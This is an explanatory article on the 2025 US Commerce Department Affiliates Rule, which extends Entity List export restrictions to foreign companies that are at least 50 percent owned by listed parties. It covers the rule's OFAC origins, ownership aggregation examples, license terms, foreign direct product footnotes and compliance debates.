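# The 2025 BIS Affiliates Rule: how Entity List export controls were extended to majority-owned companies

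## Why BIS replaced name-by-name listing with an ownership test

The Affiliates Rule is a US export control regulation that extends the restrictions on certain blacklisted parties to the foreign companies they own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, put it into force on September 29, 2025. BIS suspended the rule from November 10 of that year, and the suspension now runs to January 10, 2027. Before the rule, BIS generally had to name a company to restrict it, and the restrictions on a parent did not cover its legally separate subsidiaries. The rule as written replaces that approach with an ownership test. If listed parties own 50 percent or more of a foreign company, their restrictions also apply to that company, even if BIS has not identified it.

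### What a listing does

BIS is the lead regulator of most US exports of commercial and dual-use goods and technology, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Releases Report on 90-Day Review of BIS* (2024). Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. BIS's rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), apply to items leaving the United States. They also cover many items already abroad when those items are reexported from one foreign country to another or transferred between parties within one, so a distributor in Singapore can break the EAR without shipping anything from the United States.

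A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Many exports don't need one. When the EAR do require a license, an exporter can skip the application if the transaction qualifies for a license exception, which is a standing authorization in the regulations for transactions that meet stated conditions. Officials decide applications under a license review policy, which can range from case-by-case review to a flat policy of denial. The policy for a single company can vary by item. When BIS listed BGI Research, a Chinese company that collects and analyzes genetic data, in *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), it prescribed case-by-case review for a few categories, including items needed to detect and treat infectious disease, and a presumption of denial for everything else.

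The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties to which exporters may not send specified items without a license. To add a party, the government needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined where appropriate by Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. A listing adds license requirements and removes most license exceptions. Exporters can always apply for a license, as BIS noted when announcing the Affiliates Rule in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), but reviewers generally start from a presumption of denial. The list dates from 1997, when it was aimed at nuclear proliferation. By September 2025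 it covered more than 3,400 parties, according to the risk intelligence firm Kharon.

### The legally distinct standard

How much of a corporate family a listing covered used to depend on legal form. BIS called this test the legally distinct standard and described it in the preamble to the new rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025). A listing covered the named company and any part of it in the same country that was not a separate legal entity, such as a branch, even one trading under another name. It did not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, unless BIS listed that subsidiary too.

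A listing's coverage was also limited by location. BIS gave the example of a company listed under China with a sales office in Malaysia. Although the office is legally part of the Chinese company, the listing did not cover it unless BIS had also listed the office or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company.

Using a subsidiary to evade a listing already violated export controls before the Affiliates Rule, but such subsidiaries were sometimes hard to identify, according to remarks by Matthew Axelrod, who used to run export enforcement at BIS, in Export Compliance Daily's *50% Rule Could Make Entity List Additions More Difficult* (2025). An exporter could sell to an unlisted subsidiary in good faith, and it was difficult for an outsider to see what happened to the goods afterwards within the corporate family.

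BIS added Inspur Group, a Chinese cloud computing company, to the Entity List effective March 2, 2023, for acquiring and trying to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernization. It did not add six of Inspur's subsidiaries, five listed under China and one under Taiwan, until March 25, 2025, in *Additions to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS wrote that the six had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items. During the two years in between, Inspur's listing alone did not require exporters to get a license to sell to these subsidiaries.

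Tom's Hardware, in *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*, reported that Inspur had used some of the six subsidiaries to get around the restrictions on the parent. BIS did not make that claim in its notice, and it gave no ownership percentages there, so the notice doesn't show whether a 50 percent test would have caught all six. The episode is good evidence of the delay in listing subsidiaries one at a time, but weaker evidence for the 50 percent threshold.

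Listing subsidiaries together with their parent did not solve the problem either. In October 2023 BIS listed Shanghai Biren Technology, a Chinese developer of advanced computing chips, along with more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries. Analysts at Kharon then found two more Biren subsidiaries, which the listing did not cover because they were formed after BIS published it. Koren's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a different kind of evasion, renaming. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 over electronics for Iranian weapons, and had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 as the firm changed its name. An ownership test would have helped with Biren's new subsidiaries, but it does little about a listed company that changes its own name, as Tenco did.

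### The Treasury model

BIS eventually adopted a test from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions for the Treasury Department. OFAC keeps the Specially Designated Nationals List, or SDN List, of persons whose property it has blocked. Americans may not deal in that property and generally may not do business with the listed persons.

That left unclear whether one could do business with an unlisted company if one of its shareholders was on the list. In *From The Department of Questions That Should Have Been Answered Already*, the lawyer Burns (2008) guessed that this question had prompted many calls to OFAC. OFAC answered it on February 14, 2008, in *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property Are Blocked*. A blocked person who owns 50 percent or more of a company, directly or indirectly, has an interest in all of that company's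 property. The property is therefore blocked, even if the company itself is not listed. Burns pointed out that because the threshold is 50 percent "or greater", the rule covers an equal joint venture with a blocked partner.

A reader who signed as a former OFAC employee posted an early complaint under Burns's article. Treasury had just blocked the Syrian businessman Rami Makhlouf without naming the businesses he owned. The commenter objected that every bank, insurer and exporter now had to work out the list separately, and that the assets might be gone by the time they finished. Exporters and their lawyers raised much the same objection against BIS seventeen years later.

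The 2008 guidance referred to "a" blocked person, in the singular. According to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance on Aggregation of Ownership Interests* (2014), OFAC informally advised until August 2014 that it did not add together the stakes of several blocked persons. A company owned in equal thirds by three blocked persons would not have been blocked, because none of them held at least 50 percent.

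OFAC closed this gap on August 13, 2014, with its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property Are Blocked* (2014), which adds together the stakes of all blocked persons. The guidance replaced the 2008 text, as OFAC's formal notice, *Publication of Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), confirms. The company in the example was now blocked, and so was one in which two blocked persons held 30 and 25 percent. White & Case expected the change to affect joint ventures with two or more blocked members most, and to matter immediately for the sanctions over Ukraine. The change also made screening harder, because a company checking a business partner now had to add up the stakes of all blocked shareholders even if none held half alone.

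Both versions test only ownership, not control. OFAC only advised caution in dealing with companies that a blocked person controls but owns less than half of, and warned that they might be sanctioned next.

### How the idea reached BIS

Applying the ownership test to export controls requires an extra argument. OFAC's reasoning is about property, because a blocked person who owns half of a company partly owns its assets. The EAR regulate where goods end up, so BIS has to argue that a company is likely enough to pass goods to its majority owners to justify treating it as one of them. BIS itself drew this distinction between property and behavior in the preamble to the 2025 rule.

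Republicans in Congress had pressed for the step well before then. On December 7, 2023, Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a report accusing BIS of enabling a "virtually unrestricted flow" of American technology to companies under Chinese Communist Party control, according to the committee's release, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). McCaul wanted every Entity List designation to cover the listed company's entire corporate network. At a minimum, he wanted BIS to adopt OFAC's 50 percent rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*. Policymakers and experts outside the committee had also long favored an OFAC-style rule to close loopholes, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions*.

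BIS had not yet adopted Treasury's ownership test when, in March 2024, it imposed its own license requirements on persons sanctioned under some Treasury programs. Exporters asked which ownership test applied, and BIS said it was using its "legally distinct" standard, which treated a subsidiary as separate from its owner. A majority-owned subsidiary of a Specially Designated National could be blocked under Treasury's rules but fall outside the new BIS requirement.

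Landon Heid, President Trump's nominee for the BIS post that oversees the Entity List, revived the proposal on April 10, 2025, while testifying before the Senate Banking Committee. Senator Jim Banks raised the concern that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had obtained controlled Nvidia chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Heid replied that companies had been able to import the goods by telling Commerce that their Malaysian affiliate was not on the list. He argued that sanctions law had dealt with this long ago and that export controls could copy it: "It's a simple fix you could do relatively quickly." Export Compliance Daily reported the exchange in *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List* (2025). Heid's written testimony, *Prepared Statement of Landon J. Heid* (2025), mentioned the president's call to close loopholes but not an ownership test. Trump withdrew the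 nomination in September, the month in which BIS issued the rule.

Axelrod gave a more divided view at a Kharon webinar that May. He said BIS's enforcement staff had been frustrated by how easily a listed company could set up a subsidiary. He gave little weight to the complaint that exporters could never screen for ownership, since OFAC already required them to. But he worried that an automatic rule could reach too far, restricting both a company's sensitive-technology division and a division making harmless goods. Under the rule BIS later wrote, restrictions pass from an owner to the companies it owns, so they would reach the harmless business only if the listed one owned it. As an example, The Wire China pointed to two schools wholly owned by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List.

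Axelrod also worried that the rule might lead BIS to list fewer companies, though each listing would have a wider effect. If listing one company also restricted its subsidiaries, each department on the committee would have to check whether it depended on any of them. The Pentagon, for example, might find that the listing affected one of its contractors. Such conflicts would make it harder to get a majority vote for a listing.

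Bloomberg Law's *US Plans Wider China Tech Sanctions With Subsidiary Crackdown* (2025) reported on May 30, citing unnamed sources, that officials were writing a rule for majority-owned subsidiaries. Tim Mooney, acting director of BIS's regulatory policy division, confirmed this at an advisory committee meeting on June 10. He called the existing system a "Whac-A-Mole" problem because BIS would list a company, the company would create a wholly owned subsidiary, and BIS would have to write another rule. He also acknowledged arguments on both sides, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Official Confirms Agency Is Working on 50% Rule for Entity List*.

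The rule's timing remained uncertain through the summer. A former BIS official thought it might be delayed if the administration saw it as harmful to trade talks with China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official Entity List 50 Rule Could Face Delays* (2025). In July, BIS nominee David Peters avoided a direct answer when asked whether he would restrict all subsidiaries automatically, promising only that the list would remain "an effective tool", according to the publication's *BIS Nominee Advanced by Senate Panel Commits to Vigorous Enforcement* (2025).

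### BIS's reasons in September 2025

The first reason BIS gives in the Federal Register preamble is diversion: listed companies could create new foreign companies and use them to deceive exporters into supplying goods that the listing was meant to block. BIS cites no cases or figures at this point in the preamble, though the Biren subsidiaries fit the description.

BIS's second reason was to reduce its own work. It had frequently published additional rules to name affiliates of companies already on the list, and an ownership test would reduce the need for them. But much of the work passes to exporters, who must now find out who owns their customers. BIS conceded that this could take more time and money than checking names, especially where a listed owner is privately held. It also acknowledged that the Consolidated Screening List, the government's combined list of restricted parties, would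 no longer show every company subject to the Entity List restrictions.

BIS argued that the burden would be familiar, since exporters should already be tracing ownership to comply with OFAC's rule and vendors already sold the data. That is a fair point about method, but a firm that has searched for SDNs among its customers' shareholders still has to search for Entity List parties. Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer at Akin, had argued in July that the coming rule, together with other recent controls, would require companies to "fundamentally rethink" their screening.

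BIS also defended 50 percent over a lower figure mainly by arguing that exporters already knew it, and that a different threshold would have given them a second standard to learn. Even so, the heading of that part of the preamble referred to "a Stricter Rule", and BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. BIS kept the power to list companies below the threshold by name, and had done so a few weeks earlier. That September it added, among others, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology, which Kharon describes as a minority-owned subsidiary of Fudan. The new test would not cover such a company on the basis of its parent's minority stake alone.

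BIS took public comments on the Affiliates Rule only after it was in force. US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and delay the effective date. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export control rules from these requirements, and BIS had relied on the same section for both rounds of Inspur listings. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule as an interim final rule, which is binding immediately but can be revised later. The restrictions took effect on September 29, a day before the text appeared in the Federal Register, and BIS accepted comments until October 29.

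## Deciding whether a foreign company is covered

To apply the Affiliates Rule as written, an exporter has to determine whether a company is foreign, whether any of its owners are on a list the rule uses, whether any unlisted owners also count because listed parties own half or more of them, and what the stakes of all the owners that count add up to. The exporter has to do this for every party to the transaction, including any forwarding agent or separate end user.

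### Foreign companies and the three lists

The rule applies only to foreign companies. If a listed Chinese manufacturer owns subsidiaries in Germany and Ohio, the rule covers only the German one. The restrictions pass to majority-owned companies in every foreign country, even if BIS listed the parent under China. Excluding US companies is consistent with the Entity List itself, which contains no US persons, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). The Ohio subsidiary still isn't free to ship goods to its parent, because the parent is a listed party.

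Owners count if they are on the Entity List, the Military End-User List (MEU List), or certain parts of Treasury's SDN List. Exporters need a license to send specified items to the military end users on the MEU List. In July 2024, BIS proposed aligning the MEU List more closely with the Entity List, possibly by merging the two, and it later described the ownership test as consistent with that proposal.

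An SDN counts toward BIS's 50 percent threshold only if Treasury blocked it under a sanctions program named in section 744.8(a)(1) of the EAR, which lists the programs that trigger BIS's own license requirements. These programs generally concern Russia's invasion of Ukraine, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, narcotics trafficking and other criminal networks, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* (2025). OFAC's rule still applies to companies owned by an SDN blocked under any other program.

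BIS also restricts companies that OFAC already blocks. In the Federal Register preamble, BIS describes its controls as a backstop where OFAC has no jurisdiction. For example, one foreign company might resell American goods to another without involving any US person or bank. OFAC's sanctions might not reach that sale, but the EAR can, because they still apply to the goods outside the United States.

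### What the rule leaves out

BIS did not apply the ownership test to its Unverified List, which names parties whose use of American goods it has been unable to check for reasons outside the US government's control. BIS reasoned that those reasons might not apply to the parties' subsidiaries.

It also left out denial orders, which take away a person's export privileges. BIS's existing procedure for extending such an order to related persons gives them notice and a chance to respond, which an automatic test would not. BIS still asked the public whether it should extend the rule to both groups.

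Some Entity List entries name an address instead of a company, typically an address used by corporate secretarial or logistics firms associated with a lot of diversion. An exporter needs a license to deal with any company operating at such an address. But a company located elsewhere is not covered merely because its parent is registered there. BIS reasoned that the subsidiary may not present the same risk as businesses at the listed address.

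The EAR also restrict certain sales to military end users that BIS has not named, if they meet a definition in the regulations. The Affiliates Rule depends on ownership by a listed party, so it does not cover a company owned only by unlisted military end users, though the company may meet the definition itself. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* gives hospitals as an example. A hospital that belongs to an organization on the MEU List is covered even if it does no military work, because BIS declined to treat hospitals differently from other companies, but one that belongs to an unlisted military body is not automatically covered.

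Restrictions pass from an owner to the companies it owns, but listing a subsidiary does not by itself restrict its parent or the parent's other subsidiaries. BIS only advises caution with the parent, which it may list later, and tells exporters to make sure the goods are not meant for the listed subsidiary. This seems a little inconsistent with a rule about diversion, since a parent can presumably pass goods to a subsidiary as easily as the reverse. However, covering parents could restrict large conglomerates because of one small listed business.

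A company with a listed owner may still be exempt, because the government committee that manages the Entity List can exempt some or all of a listed party's affiliates. Any exemption would appear in the owner's entry, so an exporter has to read that entry.

### Adding up the stakes

In BIS's example, two companies on the Entity List, A and B, own 35 and 15 percent of an unlisted Company C. Together they own 50 percent, which is enough for C to be covered, even if A and B are unrelated.

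Stakes held by parties on different lists are also added together. If an Entity List party and an MEU List party each own 25 percent of a company, the company is covered because their combined stake is 50 percent. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Introduces New Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains this example, which comes from the answers BIS published on the day the rule took effect (Entity List FAQs 41 to 53).

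OFAC counts ownership stakes more narrowly. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) notes that OFAC adds together the stakes of persons blocked under different sanctions programs, but does not add the stakes of blocked persons to those of persons under lesser sanctions. Lesser sanctions include the Sectoral Sanctions Identifications List, which OFAC created in July 2014 over Ukraine. OFAC restricts certain transactions with companies on the list but does not require anyone to block their property. OFAC's *Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interest in Property are Blocked* (2017) describes a separate 50 percent test for stakes held by these companies, which leads only to the same restrictions.

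OFAC counts blocked persons' stakes separately from those of parties under sectoral sanctions, while BIS adds stakes across its lists. If a blocked person owns 30 percent of a company and a party under sectoral sanctions owns 20 percent, neither count reaches 50 percent, so OFAC's rule does not apply. BIS would cover a company with a 30 percent owner on the Entity List and a 20 percent owner on the MEU List, even though those two lists also carry different restrictions. An exporter's software built for OFAC's rule therefore needs a new way of adding stakes as well as more names.

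A company can be half owned by listed parties and still fall outside both the BIS and OFAC rules. This happens if an Entity List party owns 30 percent and an SDN from a program not named in § 744.8(a)(1) owns another 20 percent, because BIS counts only the 30 percent and OFAC counts only the 20 percent.

### Indirect ownership

An owner's stake can count even if the owner is not on any list. BIS continued its example with Company D, in which C owns a 50 percent stake. C is unlisted, but A and B together own half of it, so C is subject to restrictions and its stake in D counts. D is therefore covered too, although A and B's combined economic stake in it is only 25 percent (half of C's 50 percent).

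The same thing happens with a single listed owner. In one of the FAQs that Baker McKenzie quotes, Company A is on the Entity List and owns 50 percent of B, which owns 50 percent of C. BIS tests each level in turn rather than multiplying the percentages. A's stake makes B covered, so B's entire 50 percent stake counts toward C and makes C covered too, even though A's economic stake in C is only 25 percent. If C owned half of another company, that company would also be covered, with A holding an economic stake of 12.5 percent.

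OFAC has long counted this way. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014) called it a "light switch" rule. If restricted parties own at least half of an intermediate company, all of that company's holdings count in full; otherwise, none count. The ownership structure can therefore matter more than a restricted party's economic share. The table below applies OFAC's method, with A as the only restricted party.

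| Arrangement | A's economic stake in the last company | Stake that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 50% of B; B owns 50% of C | 25% | 50% | C is covered |
| A owns 50% of B and 50% of C; B and C each own 25% of D | 25% | 50% | D is covered |
| A owns 25% of B and 25% of C; B and C each own 50% of D | 25% | 0% | D is not covered |
| A owns 49% of B and 40% of C; B owns 60% of C | 69.4% | 40% | C is not covered |

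In the last case, from Davis Polk, A owns less than half of B (49 percent), so B is not covered and its 60 percent stake in C does not count. Only A's direct 40 percent stake in C counts, so C is not covered either, even though A's total economic stake in C is 69.4 percent (0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40).

BIS has expressly confirmed the first result in the table. The second follows from the wording of the rule, which counts unlisted companies that are restricted because of their owners. BIS has not expressly confirmed the last result, the 69.4 percent case. Davis Polk noted that BIS's FAQs did not explicitly repeat OFAC's answer, but thought a similar analysis likely because BIS had said it was adopting the rule that OFAC had used for years. Baker McKenzie was more definite that BIS calculates indirect ownership as OFAC does, but in its example the method brings a company under the rule rather than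 leaving one out.

OFAC's answer is probably the right one for BIS's rule too, but an exporter who uses it is relying on an inference. OFAC defines indirect ownership as ownership through companies that blocked persons own at least half of. The guidelines that BIS added to the EAR use the word "indirectly" without repeating that definition, so on their own they might allow BIS to count the 29.4 percent of C that A holds through B, for a total of 69.4 percent. BIS is also trying to prevent diversion, and the risk doesn't look smaller when A holds more than two thirds of a company's economic value than when it holds a quarter.

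Shanghai Suochen Information Technology, a publicly traded Chinese company that develops engineering software, and its subsidiaries are a real example of an ownership chain. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added Suochen to the list effective September 12, 2025, because it developed such software for key customers in China's military-industrial complex. The notice did not name Suochen's wholly owned subsidiary, Shanghai Suochen Digital Technology. In December 2024, Suochen (索辰科技) announced in a Chinese-language stock exchange filing, *关于全资子公司以股权转让方式收购宁波麦思捷科技有限公司55%股权的公告* (2024), that this subsidiary would buy 55 percent of Ningbo Masijie Technology, a maker of software and electronic equipment, for 88 million yuan. After BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, Kharon reported that the subsidiary held the 55 percent stake and that Ningbo Masijie was not on the Entity List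 by name.

An exporter who searched the Entity List for Ningbo Masijie or its majority shareholder would find neither. The listed company is Suochen, which wholly owns that shareholder, a digital subsidiary. Under the Affiliates Rule as written, Suochen's full ownership makes the subsidiary covered, and the subsidiary's 55 percent stake then makes Ningbo Masijie covered. Multiplying the two stakes also gives 55 percent, so the result does not depend on the light switch method. If Suochen owned only 60 percent of the subsidiary, its economic stake in Ningbo Masijie would be 33 percent, and Ningbo Masijie would still be covered, but only because of the light switch method.

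Kharon found that the same subsidiary held 52 percent of Beijing Fudi Guangtong Technology Development, which supplied training equipment to the Chinese military in 2022. DEMX, a Hong Kong subsidiary that BIS listed together with Suochen, owns one company in the United Kingdom and another in Hungary. Kharon concluded that the rule would apply to both, although neither appeared on any government list.

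### Control and minority stakes

A company would not be covered even if a listed party owned 45 percent of it, appointed most of its board and chose its chief executive. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), summarizing BIS's FAQs, says the rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control".

One advantage of testing ownership rather than control is that an exporter can at least try to find out how much of a company a listed party owns. Control is more a matter of judgment, and can rest on voting agreements or personal ties that outsiders never see. The disadvantage is that a listed party can reduce its stake to 49 percent and keep running the company. OFAC faces the same problem. Under its guidance, a company generally stops being automatically blocked when its blocked owners sell enough shares outside US jurisdiction to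 bring their ownership below 50 percent, but OFAC tells businesses to check that the sale was not a sham. BIS can still list a company by name if a listed party controls it without owning a majority.

BIS also treats a significant minority stake, directors shared with the listed company, and other signs of control as red flags, meaning warning signs that require an exporter to check that the goods are not meant for the listed party before going ahead. If the combined listed stake is known to be below 50 percent and the check finds no problems, the Affiliates Rule does not require a license. An exporter who knows of a listed owner but cannot establish the percentage faces a stricter requirement.

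BIS's guidelines set no percentage for a "significant" stake. A 45 percent stake presumably qualifies, but it is less clear whether 10 percent does. BIS also warns in the guidelines that it may later list a company with a significant listed shareholder or take enforcement action against that company, so an exporter has a commercial reason for caution even when no license is required.

Ownership percentages do not matter if a company is acting as a front or agent for a listed party. General Prohibition 10, a separate provision of the EAR, bars dealings in goods when a person knows that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. ArentFox Schiff noted that BIS pointed out in its updated FAQs that this prohibition applies to companies outside the Affiliates Rule, including those with no corporate tie to the listed party.

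### A listed party's own foreign branches

Separately from the ownership test, the rule as written applies a listed party's restrictions in all foreign countries. The restrictions therefore cover the party's own foreign branches, such as the Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company. Before the rule, listings generally did not cover such branches. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) noted that only three parties on the Entity List were subject to a worldwide license requirement.

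BIS set this out in a compliance table in the preamble and repeated it in the FAQs. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff wrote that the detail seemed to be buried there, and asked readers to tell them if they could find it in the regulations. Their complaint is fair, because a preamble explains a rule but only the amendments change the EAR. The new paragraph in § 744.11 extends restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own, but a branch is the listed party itself rather than a company it owns.

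BIS's current FAQs also make the earlier position less clear. BIS reissued them without questions 41 to 53 on November 10, 2025, when the suspension began. Two of the remaining answers state that a listed party's obligations apply to its branches and that its license requirements apply regardless of its location, and neither is limited to the country of the listing. Read literally, they would require a license for the Malaysian office even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, which contradicts the preamble's account of how listings worked before. An exporter with such a customer would be wise to ask BIS before assuming that the suspension removes the need for a license.

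## Working out the license requirement, including when ownership is unknown

After establishing that a company is covered, an exporter has to work out which sales to it need a license. Each Entity List entry states which items need a license and how officials will review applications, and these terms vary between entries. A covered company has no entry of its own, so the Affiliates Rule as written gives it the terms of its listed owners. If it has only one listed owner, that owner's terms apply. If it has several, the most restrictive of their terms apply, under what BIS calls the rule of most restrictiveness.

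### The strictest owner sets the terms

BIS explains this in the Federal Register preamble with the example of Company C, in which A owns 35 percent and B owns 15 percent. A's entry requires a license for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. B's entry requires one only for items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of goods, software and technology that need specific controls, and officials review those applications case by case. C is subject to A's stricter terms. An American firm could sell ordinary desk chairs to B without a license, but it would need one to sell them to C and should expect a refusal.

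The result would be the same if A held 15 percent and B held 35, because the relative size of the listed stakes does not matter once they total at least 50 percent. A's terms also apply to Company D, which C half owns.

License exceptions work the same way. JSC Integral, an Entity List company involved with the International Space Station, can receive some goods under License Exception GOV, which covers certain government and space station shipments. A company that only Integral owns could also use that exception. If Integral shared ownership with another Entity List party that was not eligible for it, the company would lose the exception.

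In BIS's example, A's terms are stricter than B's in every respect, so it doesn't show what happens when each owner's terms are stricter in a different respect. Suppose one owner's entry requires a license for all items, with case-by-case review, while the other's requires one only for items on the Commerce Control List, but with a presumption of denial. The regulation applies the most restrictive license requirement, exception eligibility and review policy of "one or more of its owners". Read literally, exports to the company would require a license for all items and face a presumption of denial, which is harsher than the treatment of either owner. That would be odd for a rule meant to treat a sale to the company like a sale to its owners, but an exporter would be safer assuming it.

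### Goods made outside the United States

The EAR also cover some goods that have never been in the United States, through the foreign direct product rules. Each rule has one test for the product and another for its destination or the parties involved. A product can meet the first test if it is a direct product of specified US technology or software. BIS's table *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate product of using that technology or software. A product can also meet the first test if a factory made it with essential equipment that is itself a direct product of such technology. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore fall under the EAR even if it contains no American parts.

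For parties on the Entity List, the second test depends on numbered footnotes in their entries.

| Footnote | Parties it marks | Foreign-made goods it can bring under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Huawei, the Chinese telecom company, and its affiliates | Any item made with specified electronics, computer or telecom technology |
| 3 | Russian and Belarusian military end users and procurement networks | Any item made with US technology or software on the Commerce Control List |
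| 4 | Parties involved in supercomputing and advanced computing chips | Any item made with the footnote 1 technology or certain information security technology |
| 5 | Parties involved in producing advanced chips | Specified chipmaking equipment |

In BIS's second example, Company E has footnote 3 and owns 35 percent of Company G, while Company F has footnote 1 and owns 15 percent. Both footnotes apply to G, not just the stricter one, so a foreign-made item needs a license for G if it meets the test for either footnote. Even a small stake held by a footnoted owner can bring in the foreign direct product rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) gives the example of a company owned 45 percent by an Entity List party without a footnote and 5 percent by one with a footnote.

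Footnotes 4 and 5 matter most for AI hardware. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells servers to a data center company in Thailand that is owned 5 percent by a footnote 4 party and 45 percent by other Entity List parties. If the servers meet the product test, the manufacturer needs a US license, even though neither company is American. The same requirement applies to ordinary network switches and storage, because footnote 4 can cover any item made with the specified technology. BIS allows license exceptions for foreign-made goods under footnote 1, but *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* provides none under footnote 4.

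Footnote 5 concerns chipmaking equipment. BIS created it in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) to limit advanced chip production by parties of concern. Whether a sale needs a license also depends on where the equipment ships from and where the seller is headquartered.

The Affiliates Rule adds less for the most advanced AI chips than it might seem, because a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, already covers sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that the license requirement still applied to these companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced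 Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needs a license for such chips even if no company in its corporate family is on a list.

The ownership test would matter more for less advanced hardware. It would also matter for joint ventures whose ultimate parent is outside those countries but in which listed parties together own half. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule that again uses the headquarters test, this time for data centers that rent out computing power. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips if a party knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country.

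### When the percentage is unknown

Red Flag 29 applies when an exporter knows that a foreign party to the transaction has an owner on the Entity List or the MEU List, or an unlisted owner that is restricted because of its own owners. Under the EAR, knowledge includes having reason to know, so the red flag still applies if an exporter ignores good evidence about a customer's shareholders.

If an American maker of laboratory equipment learns that a Chinese company on the Entity List holds shares in a Hungarian distributor, the exporter must first try to find out how large the stake is. The size of the stake normally determines whether the rule covers the distributor.

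If the exporter cannot determine the size of the listed owner's stake in the distributor, it must apply the terms of the owner's Entity List entry to the distributor. It needs a license or an available license exception only if that entry requires a license for the equipment. If the entry applies only to items on the Commerce Control List and the equipment is not on it, Red Flag 29 does not require a license.

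An unknown stake therefore has much the same effect as a majority stake. BIS treats it this way because listed companies may conceal their holdings to avoid the restrictions. Morrison Foerster notes that if the exporter ships without a license and the distributor turns out to be covered, BIS may treat the decision to ship as evidence of a knowing violation, which can increase the penalty.

Red Flag 29 does not mention the SDN List, and BIS did not add the duty to section 744.8, which covers SDNs. Red Flag 29 alone therefore does not require a license when an exporter knows that an SDN owns an unknown share of a customer. Going ahead would still be risky. If the SDN owns at least half, the exporter would need a license anyway, and OFAC's rule might also block the customer.

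### Liability without knowledge

BIS says it enforces these requirements under strict liability. An exporter that ships without a required license commits a violation even if it did not know that a listed party owned the customer. Its ignorance can affect only the penalty. If the Hungarian distributor's listed majority owner held its shares through a front, and the exporter found no trace of it, the sale would still be a violation, even though Red Flag 29's duty to investigate applies only when the exporter knows of a listed owner.

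The US-China Business Council, which represents around 270 American companies that do business in China, challenged this in its comment on the rule. It pointed out that General Prohibition 5 of the EAR bars "knowingly" supplying prohibited end users, and that BIS had not changed that wording. The Council argued that BIS had introduced strict liability only through the preamble and its FAQs.

BIS can answer that § 744.11 requires a license whenever a listed party takes part in a transaction and sets no condition about the exporter's knowledge. But the Council's argument has some force as a matter of fairness. The Council conceded that BIS may in practice have held exporters strictly liable for failing to check a public list. Anyone can check such a list, but the ownership of a private company may not be public. Troutman Pepper Locke warned that no screening tool has complete ownership data,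 and questioned whether exporters could fully comply if BIS penalized them for owners that an advanced tool had missed.

The license requirement is less clear for foreign-made goods. They come under the Entity List footnotes only if there is knowledge that a footnoted party is involved, so if the seller doesn't know this, the EAR may not cover the goods at all. The sentences that BIS added to § 734.9 extend the footnotes to majority-owned companies, but they do not specify whether the seller must know who owns the buyer.

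### Applying for a license or an exclusion

A license application for a covered company must name its listed owners, give the percentage they own and explain how the applicant worked it out. If the percentage is unknown, the applicant must still name the listed owners, describe its research and explain why it could not find the figure. The regulation requires applicants to identify the type of application by writing "Affiliates rule" in Block 9 of the form, but BIS told them in its FAQs to write "50 percent ownership rule", according to ArentFox Schiff.

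If BIS finds during its review that listed parties own less than half of the company, it returns the application without action and notes that no license is required. Troutman Pepper Locke describes this as a way to get an official ruling on ownership. BIS said it might publish such findings for other exporters. It did not explain what would happen if its own officials could not establish the percentage either, a question ArentFox Schiff raised. The firm also hoped BIS would accept a public internet search from small exporters that could not afford a screening company.

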